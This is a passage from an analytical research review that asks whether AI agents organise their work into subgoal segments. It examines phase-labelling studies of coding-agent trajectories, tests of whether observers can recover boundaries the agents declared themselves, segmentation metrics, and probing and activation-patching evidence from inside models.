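We can read recorded trajectories instead of computing boundaries from statistics, labelling what the agent was doing at each turn and checking whether the same label lasts for many turns in a row. The claim that trained agents work in subgoal segments is based on this kind of reading. Three other groups have labelled thousands of coding runs by fixed rules, which makes their results easier to check.

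### Segments seen by eye

In *HiPER*, Peng and colleagues report that they inspected successful trajectories of trained flat agents and found "coherent stretches of actions separated by sparse transition points". Each stretch served one subgoal, and the pattern appeared across tasks. They list this observation as a separate contribution and use it to motivate their training method.

The only published support is that inspection and one illustrated task, cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet. Peng and colleagues don't say how many runs they read, who marked the boundaries or how long the stretches were. Their appendices include three trajectories, but no count of segments, no control and no comparison with failed runs. The agents in those trajectories were trained with HiPER and have to write down a subgoal at every turn, so the trajectories can't show what flat agents do.

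The lack of failed runs is a serious gap, because an agent that abandons a stage for good fails the task, and its run would not have been inspected. Peng and colleagues describe flat agents as prone to abandoning unfinished stages and repeating useless actions, and the same illustration includes a flat agent that may head for the cabinet before it has picked up the cup.

Peng and colleagues also point to success rates by type of task. With the smaller of their two models, flat agents trained with PPO and GRPO both completed 56.1% of the two-object tasks, compared with 74.0% and 77.4% respectively of the tasks that only require moving one object. But both completed 85.6% of the heating tasks, which add a microwave step to the one-object task. The results varied a lot between training runs, so I wouldn't put much weight on any one of these numbers. Even a clear relationship between the number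 of parts and the success rate would show only that tasks with more parts are harder, which is a fact about the tasks rather than the agent's behaviour.

The observation may well be right, but so far it is a hypothesis about flat agents and not a measurement of them.

### Three rules for labelling coding agents

Coding problems are better for studying subgoal structure because an agent can read, edit and test in almost any order. All three labelling studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench problems. The studies label phases (kinds of work, such as searching or testing) rather than subgoals.

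Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, distinguish localisation (finding the fault), patching (changing the code) and validation (checking the change). Two of the researchers and the language model GPT-5 independently assigned every tool and command to one or more phases, and the two people settled any disagreements. Many commands turned out to fit several phases, so the final rule also considers whether the file is a test file and whether the agent has already patched anything:

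- Editing an ordinary source file is patching. Editing a test file is localisation before the first patch and validation after it.
- Searching and reading are localisation, except that reading a test file after a patch is validation.
- Running code or tests is localisation before the first patch and validation after it.
- Anything else, such as submitting the finished patch, gets a general label and drops out of the sequence.

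*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' steps into four phases: exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning steps). A step's label can depend on what happened earlier. For instance, reading the file test_api.py can be exploration before the agent has written a patch and verification afterwards. Other steps always get the same label, such as exploration for a text search in the terminal and verification for running the tests. Giving all terminal commands the same label would put 70–80% of the states in the paper's reference runs into a single phase.

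The third rule, from *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026), assigns each step to one of six phases (understand, plan, implement, debug, validate or report) according to the main event in that step. A language model can add finer labels, but Shu and colleagues keep those separate from their main results.

The invented run below shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| Turn | Action | Rule of Liu and colleagues | Rule of Sahoo and colleagues |
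|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search the code for a function | localisation | exploration |
| 2 | read test_api.py | localisation | exploration |
| 3 | run the tests | localisation | verification |
| 4 | edit api.py | patching | implementation |
| 5 | read api.py again | localisation | verification |
| 6 | run the tests | validation | verification |

Both rules divide the run into four phases, but the first puts boundaries after turns 3, 4 and 5, and the second after turns 2, 3 and 4. Neither is wrong, because an agent that runs the tests before editing may be trying to locate the fault, and it is also checking whether the code works.

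Labelling rules that depend on earlier steps in a run can also create the order that appears in the labels. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, searching, reading and running code can't count as validation until the agent has patched something. A run that doesn't open with a patch will therefore almost always begin with localisation, and validation will follow patching. An agent that issued commands at random would show the same order. In household tasks the environment forces the sequence, whereas here the labelling rule is partly responsible for it.

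### How the phases follow one another

Liu and colleagues applied their rule to 4,000 trajectories. They ran two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models each on all 500 problems. After they merged neighbouring actions with the same label, runs had 8.39 phases on average and 188 at most. Most runs began with localisation. With the same model, SWE-agent usually left localisation quickly and settled into short cycles of patching and validation, while OpenHands spent longer on localisation.

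An average of 8.39 phases is evidence about behaviour only when compared with the number each run would have by chance. Suppose a run has 15 localisation, 6 patching and 9 validation actions. If those 30 labels were in random order, merging equal neighbours would leave 19.6 phases on average, so a real run with eight would be much more clustered than chance. A stricter comparison would shuffle the actions themselves and reapply the labelling rule, because the labels depend on the order of the actions.

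Even strong clustering could come from the prompt. SWE-agent's prompt includes instructions to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the error, edit the source, run the tests and think about edge cases. OpenHands uses a longer list in much the same order. A model that follows these instructions will produce localisation, patching and validation in sequence, which is not implicit structure because the prompt specifies it.

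The prompt can't explain why agents with the same instructions behave differently. Liu and colleagues describe two SWE-agent runs that used different models on the same problem from the web framework Django. With Devstral-small, the agent made five localisation actions and five patching actions, looked at the code again, patched it once more and ran a test. With DeepSeek-V3, it made six localisation actions and one patch, then submitted without running anything. Both runs fixed the fault with similar patches.

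Two runs could differ by chance, but the larger samples also show differences between models. In Sahoo and colleagues' study of OpenHands with eight models, 19 successful runs were very short, wasted no steps and skipped verification. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of these and Claude Opus 4.5 produced none, although Opus 4.5 solved more of the problems. These differences are the best evidence in the labelling studies that some of the structure comes from the agent. But they are differences in working habits, such as how readily a model tests its changes, and an agent could have such habits without pursuing distinct subgoals.

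### Successful and failed runs

Liu and colleagues conclude that successful runs are more orderly than failed ones, as we would expect if working in orderly stages helps an agent. Resolved runs almost always ended in validation, whereas unresolved runs often ended in localisation or patching. Liu and colleagues also looked for the longest phase sequences shared by at least 30% of an agent's runs, separately for resolved and unresolved problems. The table gives the most common such sequence for problems of medium difficulty, which would take a person 15 to 60 minutes, with L for localisation, P for patching and V for validation.

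| Scaffold and model | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Devstral-small | L P V P V | L P V P V P V |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3 | L P V | L P V P V |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-R1 | L P V | L P V P V |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | L P V L V | L P V L V |
| OpenHands, Devstral-small | L P V L V | L P V L V |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3 | L P V | L P V |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-R1 | L P V | L P L P V |
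| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | L P V L V L | L P V L V |

In four of the eight rows the unresolved sequence is longer, usually because of another round of patching and validation. In three the sequences are identical, and in one the resolved sequence is longer. We would also expect an extra round of patching from an agent whose first patch failed, whether or not it had a plan. With Claude Sonnet 4, which Liu and colleagues consider the strongest of the four models, most of their measures of run length and repetition did not distinguish resolved from unresolved runs either. All four models are now old, so the differences found in the weaker ones may not apply to current agents.

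Sahoo and colleagues measured order directly. Their corpus has 2,614 runs on 60 problems, and most of their analysis covers the 47 problems with at least five successful runs, which leaves 1,136 successes and 679 failures. The coherence score of a run is

coherence = F ÷ (F + B) × (1 − R ÷ T)

where F is the number of transitions that move the work forward (or into orchestration), B is the number of moves back to an earlier phase, R is the number of blind retries and T is the total number of transitions. A run with three forward moves, one backward move and no retries scores 0.75.

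The score had an AUROC of 0.728, so a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed run about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Successful runs tend to be more orderly, but the two groups' scores overlap a lot.

Returning to earlier work is not in itself a sign of failure. Sahoo and colleagues found regression loops, in which the agent cycles back through earlier work, in 38.7% of successful runs and 39.5% of failed ones. Among the successful runs, 47.6% of those they rated "Ideal" contained loops, as did 18.0% of those they rated worst. They attribute similar patterns elsewhere in their data to length, since thorough runs are longer and have more chances to loop.

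Runs can also succeed without being orderly. Sahoo and colleagues classify 122 of the 1,136 successful runs (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", which reached a working patch by a poor process, and 94.3% of these lacked verification. The score behind this label compares each run with other successful runs on the same problem. Sahoo and colleagues accept that 15 of the 122 had found a valid but unusual route.

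In the third study, Shu and colleagues collected 2,500 runs by trying all 500 problems with five combinations of scaffold and model, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. The clearest sign of failure was the search loop, which is ten or more consecutive searches or reads without an edit or a test. Search loops appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of resolved ones, the largest difference in the study, and they were also more common in failures on a harder benchmark. Any rule that treats searching and reading as one phase would find no transition in a search loop, so a long, coherent stretch can come from an agent that is stuck as easily as from one with a clear aim.

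They also looked for the opposite pattern, phase oscillation, in which an agent switches between the same two phases at least three times within six actions. This occurred in 29.6% of failed runs and 23.4% of resolved ones. It was also more common on hard problems (37.8%) than on easy ones (19.7%), as were search loops (67.6% versus 34.2%). Agents fail more often on hard problems, so part of the gap between failed and resolved runs probably reflects difficulty.

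The studies seem to contradict each other on how runs end. Shu and colleagues found no recognised validation command near the end of 63.2% of resolved runs and 58.2% of failed ones, whereas Liu and colleagues found that resolved runs almost always finished in validation. The two studies looked at different agents and also defined validation differently. Shu and colleagues require a recognised validation command after the last source edit and within the last five actions, while Liu and colleagues also count reading a test file or running any Python script after a patch. Shu and colleagues' software probably also misses many of the tests that agents run, because it registered a passing validation command in fewer than 5% of runs in every setting.

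Phase labels don't capture some of the differences between successful and failed runs. Shu and colleagues aligned failed runs with successful runs on the same problem and compared which files and functions the agents worked on. In the median case, the functions first differed around 20 steps before the failed run ended. Reading the wrong function gets the same phase label as reading the right one, so two runs can have identical phase sequences even though only one is making progress.

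### Subgoals supplied from outside

Another way to label a run is to start with a list of subgoals and check when the agent completes each one. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) do this for agents doing tasks on websites in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They use a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether the agent has reached each subgoal. Their training method, MiRA, rewards the agent for reaching subgoals as well as for the final result. It raised the success rate of the open model Gemma 3 12B from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of web tasks.

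If an agent trained with rewards for reaching listed subgoals completes them steadily and in order, the pattern can't count as implicit structure, because the training rewarded it. Completion records from before that training avoid this problem, but they still show only when the agent achieved something on the list, not what it was trying to do in between.

An agent can spend most of a run between completed subgoals. Wang and colleagues used an automated analyser to sort the failures of existing web agents, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through in nearly half of its runs and a version of Gemma trained on human demonstrations in more than 30%. A stuck agent may be persisting with one subgoal, switching among several or repeating actions aimlessly, and a list of completed subgoals would not distinguish these cases.

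### Language models as annotators

A fixed rule uses the type of action and perhaps the file to divide up a trajectory, but a language model can also use the content. It might detect that an agent has switched from looking for one fault to looking for another, even though both involve reading files. *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* uses a model to divide up trajectories.

If a prompt requires the annotator to divide a trajectory into consecutive segments that cover every turn, and to give a subgoal for each, any valid response will consist of subgoal segments, whatever the trajectory looks like. Even for a random agent's successful run, the annotator could easily find plausible names ("search the kitchen", "clean the cup"). Only the positions of the segments, not their existence, can therefore provide information about the run.

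A fairer prompt would let the annotator leave turns unassigned or say that the run has no clear subgoals. The researchers could also mix in random agents' successful runs and shuffled trajectories without telling the annotator which is which. If the annotator segmented these just as confidently, its segments of real runs would be poor evidence of structure.

Researchers usually check boundary positions by measuring agreement between annotators, but some agreement arises by chance. If two annotators each place two boundaries at random in the 12-turn cup run, they share at least one about 35% of the time. If each places five, they share at least one about 99% of the time and share more than two on average. Counting boundaries one turn apart as matches would raise these figures further. A raw agreement figure therefore means little without the number of boundaries and a chance baseline.

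The best reliability figure in these studies comes from labelling single actions. Sahoo and colleagues had five software engineers and two language models sort 200 actions into their four phases. The annotators reached a Fleiss' κ of 0.933, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least two thirds of them chose the same label for 192 of the 200 actions. So people and models can agree closely when the categories are few and well defined. But Oderinwale found almost no agreement between model families, so not every classification of coding trajectories is this reliable.

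The automatic rule matched the annotators' majority label on 93.8% of those 192 actions. The errors cluster where the label depends on context, mainly when an agent reads a file after making an edit. In Sahoo and colleagues' results table, the rule missed only one of the 55 actions that the annotators called verification, but it applied that label to about nine actions that they had put in other categories. This implies that the rule overcounts verification, which would make agents look more careful about checking their work than the annotators thought they were. Sahoo and colleagues instead write that the rule is cautious in the context-dependent cases and chooses exploration where people chose verification.

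Labels that are 93.8% accurate per action can also produce many false boundaries. A run of 30 actions would contain about two wrong labels, and a wrong label in the middle of a stretch splits it, which creates two false boundaries. Two such errors would add four false boundaries to a run with eight phases, which has only seven real ones. Smoothing out single-action stretches would remove many of these errors, but it would also delete real phases that consist of one action, such as an edit.

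Shu and colleagues are more cautious about labels from a language model. They had GPT-5.4 choose each label from a fixed list of actions, each belonging to one phase, and warn that the labels could change with the model, the prompt or the provider. They use these labels only for exploratory results, including the figures for phase oscillation.

Making phase labels more reliable would not turn them into subgoal labels. If a problem report describes two unrelated faults, an agent might find, fix and test one and then the other. That agent has pursued two subgoals, but phase labels would divide its run into six parts. An agent that instead finds both faults, then fixes both and then tests everything would have three phases, and it would be hard to say where the segment for one fault ends.

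Such a problem is the coding equivalent of two independent errands if neither the code nor the prompt favours an order. If the annotators recorded which fault each action concerned, they could count the switches between faults and compare the count with those from shuffled runs and failed runs. Consistently few switches would support the behaviour claim, but not the representation claim.

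## Blind tests against boundaries that the agent declared

Phase labels record the kind of work an agent is doing but not which fault it is working on, which the agent itself could report. Wei (2026), in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, had coding agents announce each new explanation of a fault as they worked, then deleted the announcements and tested whether observers could still recover the segments. The announcements provide a separate record for checking the observers' segments.

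### Agents that announce their hypotheses

In Wei's study, a hypothesis is a checkable conjecture about the cause of a problem, the part of the code that contains it, or what a repair has to change. A plan to read a particular file doesn't count. Each announcement of a hypothesis starts a segment, which lasts until the next announcement or the end of the run. In one run, a program for cleaning up web pages returned elements in reverse order. The agent went through four hypotheses before it found the cause, a function that removed the first open element instead of the last. The longest segment was almost six times as long as the shortest.

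Such a segment can contain reading, editing and testing, which makes it closer to a subgoal than the phases in the labelling studies. But a hypothesis is a belief, not an aim. An agent that first checks a suspected cause and then fixes it has arguably pursued two subgoals under one hypothesis.

The corpus contains 904 trajectories from 790 tasks, mostly repairs to code repositories, programming problems and work in a terminal. The median segment has 9.5 tool calls, and a tenth of the segments have 37 or more. The trajectories that contributed segments have a mean of 3.59 segments and a median of two, so at least half of them contain no more than one boundary. Announcements average 52 tokens and make up 9.8% of the text the agents wrote, or 0.57% of the whole transcript, which consists mainly of tool output.

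Outside feedback prompted some of the agent's changes of hypothesis. If its solution failed the hidden tests, the agent saw the failure and tried again. If it still failed, a reviewer model that could see the correct repair rejected the current approach and suggested a direction to investigate. A boundary that follows such feedback isn't evidence that the agent divides up its work unprompted.

### Matching actions to hypotheses

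Wei first tested whether the actions in a segment fit the hypothesis announced for it. A trajectory with K hypotheses has K blocks of actions. A language model reads one block together with all K hypotheses and is asked to pick the one that governed it, so a random guess is right with probability 1/K. The wrong options come from the same run, so the model cannot succeed just by recognising the project or task. Wei also removed the text of the hypotheses wherever it recurred in the trajectory. Without this step, accuracy was 0.576, because the model could find the answer by matching strings.

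On 221 segments from 49 trajectories, accuracy was 0.484 against a chance level of 0.222. Accuracy did not fall as the number of options grew. It was 0.485 with three hypotheses and 0.542 with twelve, where chance is 0.083. All 49 trajectories had at least three hypotheses, so the result applies to runs with more changes of direction than usual.

Shared vocabulary explains part of this. An agent that suspects a function will probably open the file that contains it. Wei therefore scored the same items by word overlap, giving more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the trajectory. This method uses no language model and reached 0.353, half of the model's gain over chance.

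Wei used a permutation test to check whether the pairing of blocks and hypotheses affected accuracy. In a second sample of 502 segments, accuracy was 0.219 with the correct pairing and 0.108 after Wei shuffled the hypotheses among the blocks. Chance was 0.102.

These results show that agents act on the hypotheses they announce, but blocks with other boundaries might match those hypotheses just as well. To test this, Wei divided each of 374 trajectories into as many equal-length windows as it had declared segments. If a window contained parts of two segments, the correct answer was the hypothesis that covered more of it. Accuracy was 0.495 for the declared segments and 0.431 for the windows, with chance at 0.208. The declared segments did better in 162 trajectories and worse in 100, with 112 ties. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, gives p = 0.0002.

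The declared segments' advantage over equal-length windows is modest but unlikely to be luck. The windows achieved more than three quarters of the declared segments' gain over chance, so most of what the model could detect did not depend on exact boundaries. The comparison also slightly favours the declared segments, because Wei left out blocks shorter than 200 characters. This removed more declared segments than windows, and short segments are the hardest to match.

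Word overlap was almost the same for the declared segments (0.316) and the windows (0.305). Wei concludes that the declared boundaries produce segments that better fit a single explanation, not just segments that share more words. That is plausible, although a language model also recognises related terms that a word count misses, such as the names of a function and the file that defines it.

Finally, Wei moved every boundary in the second sample earlier or later by a fixed number of messages:

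| Shift in messages | −8 | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.165 | 0.223 | 0.271 | 0.219 | 0.169 | 0.153 | 0.125 |

The best position was two messages before the announcement. Wei's explanation is that an agent recognises a new direction before writing it down. The messages just before an announcement may also contain the evidence that prompted it. If the agent notices a suspicious function while still pursuing its old hypothesis, that message will match the new hypothesis. Wei reports no confidence intervals for these figures and did not test the difference, so the table shows that position matters but not exactly where the agent's aim changed.

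### Placing the boundaries without help

Finding the boundaries in an undivided run is harder than the matching test, where the observer already has the segments. Wei did this for 13 trajectories, seeing only the commands, their outputs and a machine-written description of each command. The interface hid the hypotheses and the number and location of the boundaries. Wei knew how the study defined a segment but did not know the code well.

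F1 combines precision, the share of the observer's marks that match a true boundary, with recall, the share of true boundaries that the observer found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) criticises exact matching because it counts a mark one step away from a boundary as a complete failure. A common remedy is to add a tolerance, so that a mark within a set distance of a boundary counts as a match. Wei used a tolerance of one step and let each mark match at most one boundary.

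Wei placed 62 marks and matched 24 of the 40 declared boundaries. Precision is 24/62 = 0.39, recall is 24/40 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.47. On average, 62 marks placed at random would match 11.5 boundaries, for an F1 of 0.23. The probability of doing as well as Wei by chance is below 0.0001 in a permutation test.

Coen (2025), in *When F1 Fails*, showed that a tolerant F1 depends heavily on the number of marks. In eight datasets of conversations divided into topics, changing the threshold that controls the number of boundaries altered the score more than switching methods did. Wei's random marks matched the real ones in number and fell on the same trajectories, so the number of marks can't explain the difference.

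Wei also tried a mechanical rule that puts a boundary after every test run. In coding tasks a test result is the nearest thing to a milestone, so the rule can be used to check whether the declared boundaries merely follow visible events. Wei tried a strict version, which counted only standard test commands, and a broad version, which counted any command that looked like a check.

| Method | Marks | Matches out of 40 | Expected from random marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
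|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei's reading | 62 | 24 | 11.5 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Strict test rule | 41 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Broad test rule | 273 | 29 | 29.4 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

The broad rule has the highest recall only because it puts marks almost everywhere. Neither version of the rule did better than chance, so the agents did not simply change their hypothesis whenever they ran a test. Other simple rules might do better. Wei attributes the extra marks to a reader who can't tell a change of file from a change of explanation, which suggests a rule that puts a mark wherever the agent moves to a different file. The study did not test that rule.

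Wei's success was also uneven. The matches were individually significant in four of the 13 trajectories, including one in which all five boundaries matched. These four seemed to follow a visible cycle of testing and fixing, whereas the others required an understanding of the code. Wei noticed this pattern only afterwards and presents it as a description.

### Why Pk gives a weaker result

According to *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024), a survey, the most widely used measures in the field are F1, Pk and WindowDiff. The last two are error rates, so lower is better. Both slide a window along the sequence, with a length k equal to half the average true segment:

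- Pk compares the turns at the two ends of the window. It counts an error if they are in the same segment in one division and in different segments in the other.
- WindowDiff compares the number of boundaries inside the window. It counts an error if the two divisions give different numbers.

The score is the share of window positions with an error. *Text Segmentation based on Semantic Word Embeddings* (2015) notes that random boundaries tend to score about 0.5 on Pk. A division with no boundaries also tends to score about 0.5. Wei's marks scored 0.452, only 7% better than the 0.488 for random marks, although they doubled F1.

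The cup run shows how this can happen. Its 12 turns have boundaries after turns 5 and 8, so the average segment has four turns, k is 2 and there are ten window positions. Suppose an observer marks both boundaries correctly and adds false ones after turns 2 and 10. Recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Each false boundary causes errors at two window positions, so Pk is 4/10 = 0.4. An observer who marks nothing also misjudges four positions, so Pk is the same, but recall is 0. WindowDiff is also 0.4 in both cases.

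Wei similarly attributes the weak scores to a heavy penalty for surplus boundaries. This explanation is incomplete for Pk. *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation* (Pevzner and Hearst, 2002) showed that Pk penalises a false boundary about half as much as a missed one on average, because a false boundary close to a true one affects only a few window positions. The paper proposed WindowDiff partly to remove this imbalance. Wei's random marks were also as numerous as the real ones, so they incurred penalties for surplus boundaries too.

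Near misses probably account for some of the difference. If the average segment had ten steps, k would be 5, and a missed boundary would cause five errors. A mark one step away from the boundary would still cause two errors, but Wei's F1 counts it as a full match.

Wei's marks had a WindowDiff of 0.484. This is hard to interpret without the score for random marks, because too many marks can push WindowDiff well above 0.5.

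The match count shows that Wei's marks contain real information about where the boundaries are. Pk shows that the resulting segments still reproduce the declared ones poorly, which matters to anyone who wants to use them for training. Wei chose the match count as the main measure after computing the others. The reason for preferring it is sound, but a test on a second set of trajectories, with the measure fixed in advance, would be more convincing.

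### How closely people agree on boundaries

People also disagree about boundaries in ordinary events, so a recall of 0.60 may be less poor than it sounds. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?*, divided short video clips into 20 intervals and compared which intervals the annotators had marked. Fleiss' κ was 0.294, far below the 0.933 that Sahoo and colleagues found when annotators sorted single agent actions into phases. Agreement was only slightly higher when ten people just had to accept or reject 100 proposed boundaries in long first-person videos (κ = 0.345).

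Prominent boundaries are easier to detect. In *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries in the hippocampus*, younger viewers found 82% of the 12 film boundaries that an earlier group had agreed on, and older viewers found 86%. In *Dynamic data visualizations as events*, average agreement among people watching animated maps was 0.64 in one condition and 0.61 in the other. That study used the same kind of control as Wei, which kept the number of each person's responses and randomised their timing.

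Even one person's boundaries vary. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) describes a reader who divided the same three myths into segments several times. Between 47% and 78% of the boundaries in one attempt fell exactly on a boundary from another, compared with 3–21% by chance. The reader's labels for the segments were much less stable. Annotators also differ on exact timing in programming. In *TutorTrace* (2026), they generally agreed on what a learner was doing, but placed the start and end of each activity 2.3 seconds apart on average.

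Wei's recall is within the range of these results, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A proper comparison would have several experienced programmers mark the same agent runs. The closest figures for agents come from *BenchTrace* (2026), in which two language models marked the stretches where an agent had gone wrong, rather than its subgoals. Their F1 ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across six kinds of task, counting two stretches as a match if they shared at least half of their combined length.

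Research on people also suggests that surplus marks needn't be mistakes. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* cites evidence that the boundaries people mark when they divide an activity coarsely line up with those they mark when they divide it finely. If Wei had only worked at a finer granularity, however, Wei should have marked nearly all of the declared boundaries. Wei missed 16 of the 40, so granularity can't be the whole explanation.

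### A larger test with human-labelled stages

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPProf*, ran a blind test on 405 coding trajectories that people had divided into 2,948 stages. They gave the coding agent Codex each trajectory without the stage labels and told it to mark every point where the recorded agent's responsibility changed and to give each segment a short name, such as "diagnose authentication". Codex could reread the run, revise its marks and divide segments into smaller ones.

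With exact matching, Codex's boundaries had an F1 of 0.480. The best automatic baseline, which looks for recurring patterns of actions, scored 0.266, barely better than the 0.246 from treating every recorded step as a separate group. A language model can therefore recover much more of the human division than simple statistics can.

Codex also beat the same baseline on B³ F1, by 0.764 to 0.663. B³ scores how well a method groups the right actions together rather than where it puts the boundaries. Most of the remaining errors came from dividing the work too finely. Codex placed 4,496 marks, about 1.5 for every human stage, which is close to the ratio in Wei's reading. On a dataset of computer-use tasks, the same instruction produced segments that were too coarse, and B³ F1 fell to 0.448.

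The target labels in this test are weaker evidence about agents than Wei's announcements. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) labelled each step with one of five stages, which are phases rather than subgoals: checking the environment, installing software, inspecting and debugging, patching, or verifying. Li and colleagues double-annotated 15% of their trajectories, but the agreement they report (κ = 0.73) is on the decisive error in a failed run, so we can't tell from it how closely two people would agree on the stage boundaries, or how near Codex came to that limit.

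The F1 scores of 0.47 and 0.480 are therefore similar only by coincidence, because they come from different tests. Wei's test allows an error of one step and covers changes of hypothesis, while the other requires exact matches and covers changes in the kind of work.

### Whether the announcements created the segments

The most serious limitation of Wei's study is that every agent was told to announce its hypotheses. Each announcement stays in the agent's context and may keep the agent working on that hypothesis longer than it otherwise would. Deleting the announcements before the test hides them from the observer but doesn't undo their effect on the agent. The segments are therefore not implicit structure, and neither are those of agents trained to announce subgoals.

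The shifted boundaries are weak evidence against the idea that announcements create the whole pattern. If the agents changed direction two messages before the announcement, the announcement can't have caused the change. But evidence that prompted the new hypothesis would produce the same shift, and the instruction to work with explicit hypotheses applied from the start of the run.

A direct test would run the same model on the same tasks with and without the instruction. Researchers could then compare measures that need no announcements, such as how often the agent returns to a file it had left. Similar results would suggest that the announcements mostly reveal an existing pattern. Wei did not make this comparison and does not claim that the method can recover boundaries from ordinary logs.

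Wei's training experiment doesn't settle whether the boundaries are useful either. Wei trained a model on 2,551 pairs of possible next hypotheses to prefer the one that would advance the work over the one that would stall it. On 91 test items with deliberately tempting wrong answers, the training changed none of the model's choices. On 60 items built like the training pairs, it changed four, all from wrong to right, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). The model solved 14 of 20 coding tasks both before and after training. Wei did not train a model on pairs taken at other boundaries, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the declared boundaries were responsible.

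## Evidence from inside the model

Wei's agents had to announce their hypotheses, which may have changed how they worked. Researchers can read a model's activations without asking the agent for anything, and can use them to test the representation claim directly. The clearest positive result comes from small networks that learned to imitate navigating agents. There is much less evidence for language-model agents, and nobody seems to have looked inside one for a subgoal that lasts several turns.

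### What probes and interventions can show

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads this list and adds to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is that layer's computation. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, information can survive through many of them.

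A linear probe for subgoals computes one weighted sum of these numbers for each possible subgoal and converts the sums into probabilities:

p(subgoal = g | h) = softmax(Wh)_g

The researcher fits the weights W on runs with known subgoals, leaves the model unchanged, and tests the probe on other runs. A linear probe can do very little computation, so if it succeeds, the information must already be easy to read from the model's activations. A larger probe might compute the answer itself. So besides comparing the probe with a text-only classifier, good studies vary the probe's size and retrain it on random labels to see how much it can memorise.

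A probe may find subgoal information that the model does not use. Suppose the residual stream has just two numbers. Later layers compute the action from the first number alone, while the second happens to track the subgoal. A probe could read the subgoal perfectly from the second number, but changing that number would not change any action.

In an intervention, the researcher changes the model's activations and observes the effect on its output. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another at a chosen layer and token. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. If the output doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on the information at that point, although it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

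Probes and interventions can give different results in language models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models from three families complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break could predict the last word of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the best layer switched 63% of completions to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it switched almost none, but patching the last word of the first line worked well. Those two models encoded the coming rhyme at the line break but kept relying on the original rhyme word. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models planned in the same way.

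### Subgoals in a model that predicts actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns only to predict the next action comes to represent subgoals. They trained small sequence models, not language models, from scratch on recordings of expert agents.

The experts worked in two environments. In the first, an agent on a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls had to step on certain colours in a set order. Stepping on a wrong colour ended the attempt. The colours came in four fixed pairs, and each pair counted as one subgoal. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to walk to coloured areas by controlling eight joints, and each colour counted as one subgoal.

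Each training task in the grid had three subgoals. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels. An observation showed where the agent, walls and colours were, but not which colour the agent was heading for, so the model could infer the target only from the agent's movements. The model learned to predict the next action and the next observation, with a smaller weight on the observation in the grid.

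Kobayashi and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the expert's current subgoal from the activations of the six-layer grid model. Accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle. With four equally common subgoals, chance would be 25%. The 50% is better than it sounds, because the first few steps towards one colour often lead towards another as well. The probability the probes assigned to the correct subgoal rose as the agent moved and evidence accumulated. In the models trained longest, accuracy fell again near the output.

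The paper does not report how well a classifier could do from the past observations and actions alone. The rise across layers does suggest that the model computes something about the subgoal instead of just passing its input along. But because the model is processing an expert's run, it is estimating the expert's subgoal rather than its own.

### Switching subgoals on

To find out whether the model could act on a subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a controller between two layers. It changes the residual stream e by a linear map:

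e ← e + U⁽ᵍ⁾e

Each subgoal g has its own matrix U⁽ᵍ⁾. The matrices were trained on expert runs with the model's own weights fixed, and the true subgoal at each step determined which matrix was applied.

They then tested the controllers on a longer task with six subgoals, in the order A, B, C, D, A, B, where the letters stand for the four colour pairs. None of these transitions occurs in the 16 training tasks. For example, A is followed only by C or D in those tasks. The researchers got the model to complete the new task at a high rate by switching on the right controllers in the right order. The same approach worked for the ant.

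This is stronger evidence than the probe. A controller in the grid is a simple linear change, so it is unlikely to find a route around walls by itself. The later layers must already be able to convert something like "head for A" into suitable moves. However, the researchers trained the controllers to produce the desired behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses the signal the probe reads.

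Probes worked from the middle of the model almost to the end, while controllers worked best near the middle. This is probably because the later layers turn a subgoal into a specific action, so a change near the output comes too late.

### Finding the switches without labels

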